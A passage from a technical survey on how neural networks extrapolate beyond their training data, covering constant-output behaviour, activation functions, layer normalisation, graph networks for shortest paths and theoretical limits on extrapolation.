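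This bound does not show that the output collapses. The inputs have a length of at most 1, so no output can exceed C₀. The bound stays above C₀ even if ε is zero, because its second term tends to 1 as the network gets deeper.

The remainder in an intermediate step of the proof vanishes with depth only because the calculation drops a factor of √2. With the factor restored, each layer can keep two equally strong directions. This is plausible, since ReLU removes negative values and a deep network without biases needs separate paths for positive and negative outputs. The measurements of feature length are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is.

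Newer theory supports the low-rank part of the explanation, at least early in training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how training escapes a starting point near zero. It proves that if the inputs are almost multiples of a single non-negative vector, every layer is nearly rank one along the best direction of escape.

### Growth and constancy in the same network

The networks in the theorem have no biases, so their nonzero outputs also grow in proportion to t along a ray. The theorem avoids this growth by limiting the length of the inputs.

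A network with two inputs can show both behaviours. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁).

Suppose that in the training data x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x₂ is always 0, and the label is 0.5 + x₁. The network fits the data exactly, and its output bias equals the mean label, 0.5. Both hidden units depend only on x₁.

| Input | Distance from the origin | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 100) | 100 | 0.5 |
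| (1, 100) | about 100 | 1.5 |
| (60, 80) | 100 | 60.5 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 100.5 |

At (0, 100) both hidden units output zero, and the network returns the optimal constant solution. At (100, 0) the first unit outputs 100. The two inputs are equally far from the origin, so the difference comes entirely from the direction of the shift.

The output stays constant forever only in directions where x₁ does not change. Along the ray through (0.01, 1), the output is only 1.5 at t = 100 but reaches 100.5 at t = 10,000. A network's output can therefore grow without limit in almost every direction and still be nearly constant at moderate distances.

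A large random change to the input is more likely to leave the output nearly constant when there are many inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the output depended on only one direction in pixel space, random noise of length 10 would typically move the image only about 10/√784 ≈ 0.36 along it. Real networks respond to more than one direction, but much of a random change can still have little effect on their output. The confidence theorem of Hein and colleagues applies arbitrarily far along each ray, whereas the image shifts that Kang and colleagues tested mostly change an image's content without making its pixel vector much longer.

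#### The last layer

A constant output does not prove that the features have shrunk, because the last layer can also keep the output constant when the features are large. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that we can add to the features any vector that the last weight matrix maps to zero without changing the output. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) points out that no score computed from the logits can detect such a change, but a detector that uses the features can.

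The strong directions can also cause overconfidence. Shinohara and Aizawa cite analyses that link high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs to the dominant low-rank components of features and weights (*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). In the two-input example, this corresponds to a shift along x₁.

#### Scaling and normalisation

Rescaling every input to length 1 before it enters the network would stop the output from growing along rays. The input (100, 0) would become (1, 0), with an output of 1.5, and (0, 100) would still give 0.5. Ordinary standardisation does not do this, because it shifts and scales every input by the same fixed amounts.

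Normalisation layers inside the network can also limit growth. Rocha and colleagues use them, along with softmax outputs and high-dimensional inputs, to explain why some networks settle to a constant. They restrict their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks without normalisation. But features can shrink without normalisation too. Kang and colleagues compared networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found similar trends in all three. Softmax does not explain the constant either, because it turns growing gaps between logits into near-certain predictions.

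#### Both answers can be wrong

Rocha and colleagues also argue that settling to a constant is no more correct than growing. In the two-input example, the labels could equally well follow 0.5 + x₁ + x₂, because x₂ was always 0 in training. The correct value at (0, 100) would then be 100.5, so the network's output of 0.5 would be wrong by 100. If the labels instead levelled off at 1.5 for x₁ above 1, the network would be wrong by 99 at (100, 0).

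According to Rocha and colleagues, a constant output may be the more dangerous error because people are less likely to question a plausible middle value than an absurdly large one.

### Do unfamiliar inputs always have smaller features?

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, give another reason why foreign images might have smaller features. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point. These points spread out from their common centre and line up with the weight vectors of their classes. Training does not push the features of unseen kinds of image outwards in this way.

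Liu and Qin found that a CIFAR-10 classifier's features for images of house numbers were less aligned with the class weights and closer to the origin than its features for CIFAR-10 images. They combined alignment and distance from the origin into one score. After 50 epochs, a random CIFAR-10 image had a higher score than a random house number 94.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the classifier's ordinary confidence.

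In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 pretrained ImageNet models and showed that out-of-distribution images can have larger features than ImageNet images. They attribute earlier reports of smaller features mostly to simple networks and unusually long training. Single-colour images, however, often had small features.

Short feature vectors can also make foreign images harder to detect. A common detector measures how far an image's feature vector is from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training features. In several models, this distance was small whenever the feature vector was short, so the detector accepted many foreign images. With the detector set to accept 95% of ordinary images, rescaling all feature vectors to length 1 reduced the share of foreign images it accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over the 44 models.

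Feature length depends on more than how familiar the input is. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* found that classifiers trained on imbalanced data produce features 1.13 to 1.49 times as long for rare classes as for common ones. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still uses feature length to select the informative parts of a text, assuming that text containing nothing the network has learned produces features close to zero.

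These results do not directly contradict Kang and colleagues, who measured the length of Wφ instead of φ. Large features can still have little effect on the output if they lie along directions that W stretches only slightly. But the results do mean that we cannot tell from the length of φ alone whether a prediction is close to the constant.

### Using the constant as a cautious default

The optimal constant solution depends on the loss, so we can choose a loss that makes it a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on selective classification, where a model may decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0.

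They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action, and then chose the action with the highest prediction. If a class makes up a share p of the training data, always choosing it earns

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

on average. For the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 this is −3.5, so a network that falls back to the optimal constant solution abstains. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy has no such default. Its fallback is the class frequencies, and it has no reason to abstain.

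On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, both approaches earned similar rewards on ordinary test images. As the shift increased, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. The network's rewards were also much closer than the classifier's to those of an ideal policy. That policy used the shifted data to correct its probabilities and answered only when its confidence was above 80%, where the expected reward was positive.

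The comparison shows that the default matters, but it doesn't show that reward prediction is the best way to abstain. An ordinary classifier could also abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%, without any correction from shifted data. Kang and colleagues say their method probably does not outperform the best existing ones.

The default is also not always cautious. For the ten patients, always answering "healthy" earns 0.5 on average, more than abstaining. A reward-predicting network that falls back to the constant would therefore classify every unfamiliar patient as healthy. Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 would lower this average to −0.1 and make abstaining the default.

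#### Defaults in language models

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in Llama 2 7B, a pretrained language model that they finetuned (trained further) on question answering. On unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved towards the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the finetuning data. The default therefore came from those unfamiliar examples, not from the average over all the finetuning data.

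In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the same even split between B and C.

The researchers then taught the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it increasingly gave this answer to new questions it was unlikely to know. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of whether the questions were familiar, the model's answers no longer varied with familiarity.

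Rewards had a similar effect. In another multiple-choice experiment, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

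## How activations, normalisation and features change extrapolation

A network's predictions far from its training data depend heavily on its activation function, any normalisation layers, and how its inputs are represented. ReLU networks continue in straight lines, tanh networks level off, and networks with periodic units can repeat a pattern. A network extrapolates well only if this behaviour matches how the target function continues beyond the data.

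### Three activations on the same target

Rocha and colleagues trained three networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, using a different activation in each. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−u}), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat for large positive or negative u. GELU, which is common in transformers, is uΦ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u. GELU is close to 0 for very negative u and close to u for large positive u. All three networks fitted x² almost exactly on the training interval.

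| Activation | One unit far from zero | Network beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | flat on one side, linear on the other | continues with a slope of about ±6 |
| Sigmoid | flat on both sides | levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU | flat on one side, linear on the other | final slopes of −5.93 on the left and 5.50 on the right |

To the right of 3, the ReLU network follows roughly 6x − 9. This gives 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36, and the error keeps growing.

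The sigmoid network's output does not level off at 9, the target's value at the edge of the data, because some of its units are still changing there. Far to the right, units with positive input weights approach 1 and the others approach 0, so the output approaches the output bias plus the sum of the outgoing weights of the positive-weight units. Far to the left, the other units approach 1 instead, so the two plateaus can differ.

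### Why a GELU network grows on both sides

Since a GELU unit grows on only one side, we might expect a GELU network to do the same. But two units with opposite input weights add up to

uΦ(u) + (−u)Φ(−u) = u(2Φ(u) − 1),

which approaches |u| in both directions. In the network that Rocha and colleagues trained, 34 units had positive input weights and produced the slope on the right, while 30 had negative ones and produced the slope on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, compared with a target of 40,000.

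Fitting a symmetric function such as x² normally requires some units with positive input weights and some with negative ones. Of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 had both, and their outputs grew on both sides. In the remaining network every input weight was positive, so the output on the left returned to the output bias.

ReLU networks can also grow in both directions, since ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|. A GELU network has the same final slope along every ray as a ReLU network with the same weights and biases. The two activations never differ by more than 0.17, and later layers can amplify this difference only by a fixed factor, so the two networks' outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other, however far out the input is.

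Liu, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that the output of a tanh network tends to a constant along every ray. Along the ray tv, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b has pre-activation t w·v + b. As t grows, this either goes to plus or minus infinity or stays at b. Since tanh levels off at −1 and 1, the unit's output has a limit in each case. The later layers are continuous, so the network's output has a limit too. This limit depends on the direction v and on the network's weights, and need not be close to the optimal constant solution.

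### When the activation matches the target

Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Cosine networks extrapolated cosine targets, but they were so hard to train on high-dimensional data that the experiments used only one or two input dimensions.

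With the activation u², a network with one hidden layer extrapolated quadratic targets well. It computes a sum of terms a(w·x + b)², which is always a quadratic function, and enough varied examples determine a quadratic everywhere. A network with three hidden layers failed on the same task, although it can also represent quadratics. It computes a polynomial of degree up to 2³ = 8, and small errors in such a polynomial can grow quickly outside the data. A quadratic that stays between −0.001 and 0.001 on the interval from −1 to 1 can reach at most 0.007 at x = 2, while a polynomial of degree 8 with the same bounds can reach 18.8.

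Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, survey polynomial networks that multiply the outputs of several linear maps element by element. Each further multiplication by a linear function of the input raises the polynomial's degree by one, whereas stacking layers multiplies their degrees, so N layers of degree 2 give degree 2^N. They present stacking as an efficient way to reach a high degree. A high degree is also a risk outside the training range, and ten such layers give a polynomial of degree 1,024.

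### Periodic activations

Neither a straight line nor a constant can continue a sine wave. Sine units can, but Liu and colleagues argue that they are hard to train. Shifting a sine unit's pre-activation by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima. They propose an activation called Snake,

u + sin²(au)/a,

which contains a repeating part but never decreases. Two Snake units with opposite inputs add up to (1 − cos 2au)/a, because the linear parts cancel. Many such pairs with different frequencies form a Fourier series. Liu and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function on the whole real line.

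The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In an experiment with a = 10, a Snake network continued a sine wave with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) followed the same set-up and found that Snake networks often drove the frequency as high as possible instead of finding the right one. When a was trainable, they could not learn even the Snake function. *Precise Modeling of a Complex Solenoidal Magnetic Field* (2026) also reports poor training with Snake and uses a modified version that trains better.

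Another design, *FAN* (2024), puts sine, cosine and ordinary units in the same layer. It gave small improvements on many tasks, but these are weak evidence that networks benefit from periodicity. In *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*, Jeong and Kim (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish noisy sine waves from pure noise, but did not test extrapolation. Replacing a quarter of the ReLU units with sine units raised accuracy after six epochs from 73% to 81%, while cosine units lowered it. Tanh units worked as well as sine units, although tanh is not periodic. Jeong and Kim conclude that sine helps because its slope near zero keeps gradients flowing when ReLU units are off.

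Periodic features can also extrapolate poorly when the target function is not periodic. *Spectral Gating Networks* (2026) tested a network with only sine and cosine features on the function x². The network fitted the training data well but had a mean squared error of 1.1 outside it. Adding a branch with GELU units reduced that error to 0.0009.

### What layer normalisation does along a ray

Layer normalisation takes a layer's pre-activations for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This cancels growth along a ray. Suppose a layer has three units with pre-activations t, 2t and 6t. Their mean is 3t and their standard deviation is 2.16t, so the normalised values are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 for every positive t. With biases, the values approach these limits as t grows. The ray lemma no longer applies, because dividing by a standard deviation that depends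 on the input is not piecewise affine.

Batch normalisation is a fixed affine map after training, so a ReLU network that contains it still becomes linear along every ray.

Layer normalisation makes the squares of the n values it outputs add up to n, so the next layer never receives a vector longer than √n. This limits the size of the network's output, provided no connection bypasses the normalisation, but the limit depends on the weights and can be very high.

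Ziomek and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training data. They consider fully connected networks in the NTK regime, trained to convergence, with at least one layer normalisation. In such a network K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. Let N be the number of examples, Y the largest absolute label and λ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. A standard inequality for kernel regression then limits the average prediction over random initial weights:

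|f(x)| ≤ Y √(CN/λ) for every input x.

The paper gives the bound as N√(CY/λ), which cannot be right, because doubling every label doubles the prediction but multiplies this expression by only √2. This error does not affect the conclusion that the prediction is bounded.

#### Why training matters for the bound

Ziomek and colleagues also show that the training data alone do not guarantee such a bound. Weights that minimise the training loss can still give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

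Layer normalisation need not restrict what a network can fit within a given range, and the output may level off only far outside it. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) gives a construction that adds r units that always equal 1 and r that always equal −1 to a layer before normalising. If r is large, these units keep the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1, so the other values pass through almost unchanged. With one ordinary unit equal to x and r = 1,000, the normalised value is 2.99 at x = 3 and 40.8 at x = 100, and it levels off at √2000 ≈ 44.7. Increasing r raises this limit without bound.

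#### Tests on finite networks

Ziomek and colleagues added a single layer normalisation to the small networks described earlier, which had extrapolated linearly without it. In every position they tried, the added layer made the outputs level off soon after the training data ended.

They also trained models to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On these, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the standard network. On smaller proteins the difference was only one or two percentage points. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of decision trees, is also bounded but explained only 27% of the variance on the larger proteins, so boundedness alone cannot account for the improvement.

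Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction is not always preferable, since continuing a linear trend would be better for some datasets.

### Building a nonlinear step into the architecture

A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function if its training data cover enough directions. For nonlinear tasks, Xu and colleagues suggest building the nonlinear steps into the architecture or the inputs, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear functions.

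Their main example is a graph neural network, which operates on nodes joined by edges. Each node stores a list of numbers and updates it repeatedly. In each update, a small ReLU network processes each neighbour's numbers separately, together with the length of the connecting edge, and the node usually adds up the results.

The task is to find the shortest distance from a source to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

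d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to u using at most k edges, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If one neighbour is at distance 3 along an edge of length 4, and another is at distance 5 along an edge of length 1, the new distance is min(7, 6) = 6.

If the graph network takes a minimum over neighbours instead of a sum, the small network only has to learn d + w, the neighbour's distance plus the edge length, which is linear. With a sum, a single update cannot compute the minimum correctly at large distances. Suppose a node has two neighbours, both along edges of length 1. In one graph the neighbours are at distances t and 3t, and in another both are at distance 2t. When t is large, the small network is affine in the neighbour's distance x, so it outputs px + c for some constants p and c. The sum is then 4pt + 2c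 in both graphs, but the correct answers are t + 1 and 2t + 1.

In experiments, graph networks that used a sum did well on graphs like those in training but poorly on graphs with other sizes, structures or edge lengths. Networks that used a minimum extrapolated much better, although their errors were higher when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. The same approach worked for finding the largest number of edges at any node. Xu and colleagues prove that, for this task, a one-layer network in the NTK regime learns the correct function if it takes a maximum over nodes and the training graphs are varied enough.

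#### A guarantee for graphs of any size

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove a stronger result for networks of finite width and depth that take a minimum. The network is trained to imitate K steps of Bellman–Ford. The training loss is the average error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, and the training set must include certain small graphs, most of them simple chains of nodes. If the loss is within a small ε of its lowest possible value, then on every graph the network's distances are between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times those from K steps of Bellman–Ford, where M is the number of nodes in the training set that can be reached from a source.

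The proof works by counting nonzero weights: the network needs at least as many as Bellman–Ford to fit the small graphs, and the penalty rules out any more. The remaining weights can only add and rescale distances, and the training examples determine the scale.

The theorem assumes that training reaches a nearly minimal loss. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the weights' absolute values instead in their experiments. The trained networks reached a low enough loss and extrapolated well.

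### Changing the inputs

A transformation of the inputs can also supply the nonlinear step. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity. The acceleration of object u is proportional to the sum over the other objects v of

m_v(x_v − x_u)/‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m is mass and x is position. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Giving them this expression for each pair of objects improved extrapolation. It adds no information, but the network then only has to learn a linear function.

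#### Mapping a line onto a circle

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares two tanh networks trained on sin x between −π and π. One takes x as input and the other takes the pair (sin x, cos x). Both have an average error of 0.3% on the training interval. Between π and 3π, the error is 155.9% with x and 0.3% with the pair.

Using the pair (sin x, cos x) as input makes the target linear, since sin x is the first coordinate. It also maps every test input to a point on the circle that the training data already covers, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. For example, x = 5 and x = 5 − 2π ≈ −1.28 both map to (−0.96, 0.28), so the network must give the same output for both.

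A transformation can be useful even if it leaves the test inputs outside the training range. The same study used noisy samples of x² between 1 and 2 and tested predictions between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into the line log y = 2 log x. The training inputs then run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the model still has to continue the line correctly. Ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an average error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

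#### When the features have the wrong period

In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) trained networks on periodic waves for x between 0 and 0.7, without giving them the period, and tested them up to x = 1. One set of inputs were sines and cosines with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cycles between 0 and 1. With these inputs, the networks extrapolated a wave with 24 cycles in that interval but failed on one with 22.6.

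This may be because all the features except the one-cycle pair repeat after half the interval, as does a wave with 24 cycles. A network that ignores the one-cycle pair therefore gives the same output at x = 0.9 as at x = 0.4. That is correct for the 24-cycle wave but not for the one with 22.6 cycles, which does not repeat after half the interval.

The network succeeded in both cases when given the binary digits of x instead, though both encodings did worse with 17 cycles. Powell and colleagues do not explain why the binary digits worked.

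### What data in a bounded range leave open

All these designs add an assumption that the training data cannot confirm. For instance, sin x differs by at most 0.007 between −π and π from the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

But at x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The network on the circle is right if the true function is the sine, but its average error beyond the data would be 99.8% if the true function were the polynomial.

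*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* proves a limit on how well noisy data can distinguish two such candidates. Let ε be the root mean square difference between them on the training interval, n the number of examples and σ the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in the labels. For any method of choosing between them, the probability of choosing correctly is at most

Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

for at least one of the two. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, this gives 59%, hardly better than guessing. A million examples would separate these two functions, but other pairs are even closer on the training interval and still diverge outside it.

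#### What smoothness adds

A smooth function's values on the training interval do not determine its values outside it, because the function can be exactly zero on the interval and then rise. A stronger assumption is that the function is holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex inputs and has a derivative there. Two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval also agree throughout any connected region containing that interval on which both are defined.

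Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, use this assumption to work out how far extrapolation can reach. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the function is holomorphic inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. Let ρ be the sum of the ellipse's two half-axes. Polynomials of increasing degree can then approximate the function as far as ω if

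ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ.

This is the same as requiring ω to lie inside the ellipse. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x but infinite at the complex inputs i and −i. The largest ellipse that avoids these points has ρ = 1 + √2 and crosses the real line at √2 ≈ 1.41, where the guarantee ends.

Errors in the data further limit how far the polynomial can extrapolate. At ω = 1.2, a polynomial of degree 20 can magnify an error on the training interval by a factor of about 127,000. A lower degree reduces this factor but makes the approximation less accurate. If the degree rises slowly enough to keep the magnification near √k, the error at 1.2 for this function falls roughly like k^(−0.21). Without that restriction, the error falls exponentially with the degree.

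With many variables, extrapolation can reduce accuracy less. Adcock and colleagues consider functions that are increasingly smooth in their later variables. Even inside the training range, the guaranteed error falls only as a power of the number of examples. If the function is smooth enough, the same power applies throughout a box larger by a constant factor in every direction. The box can be arbitrarily wide in the later variables if smoothness increases fast enough, though the error may then fall more slowly. The results hold for every test distribution inside the box.

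One of the theorems covers tanh networks, but only a family constructed to approximate polynomials, which does no better than they do. In one experiment, an ordinary fully connected network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. As the number of training examples grew, its error outside the training range also fell, though more slowly than its error inside.

The assumption excludes some functions that ReLU networks extrapolate well, such as |x|. This function has a corner at zero, so it is not holomorphic on any ellipse around the training interval, and the theorems do not apply to it. A ReLU network can continue |x| exactly but not x², and the reverse is true of a polynomial of degree 2.
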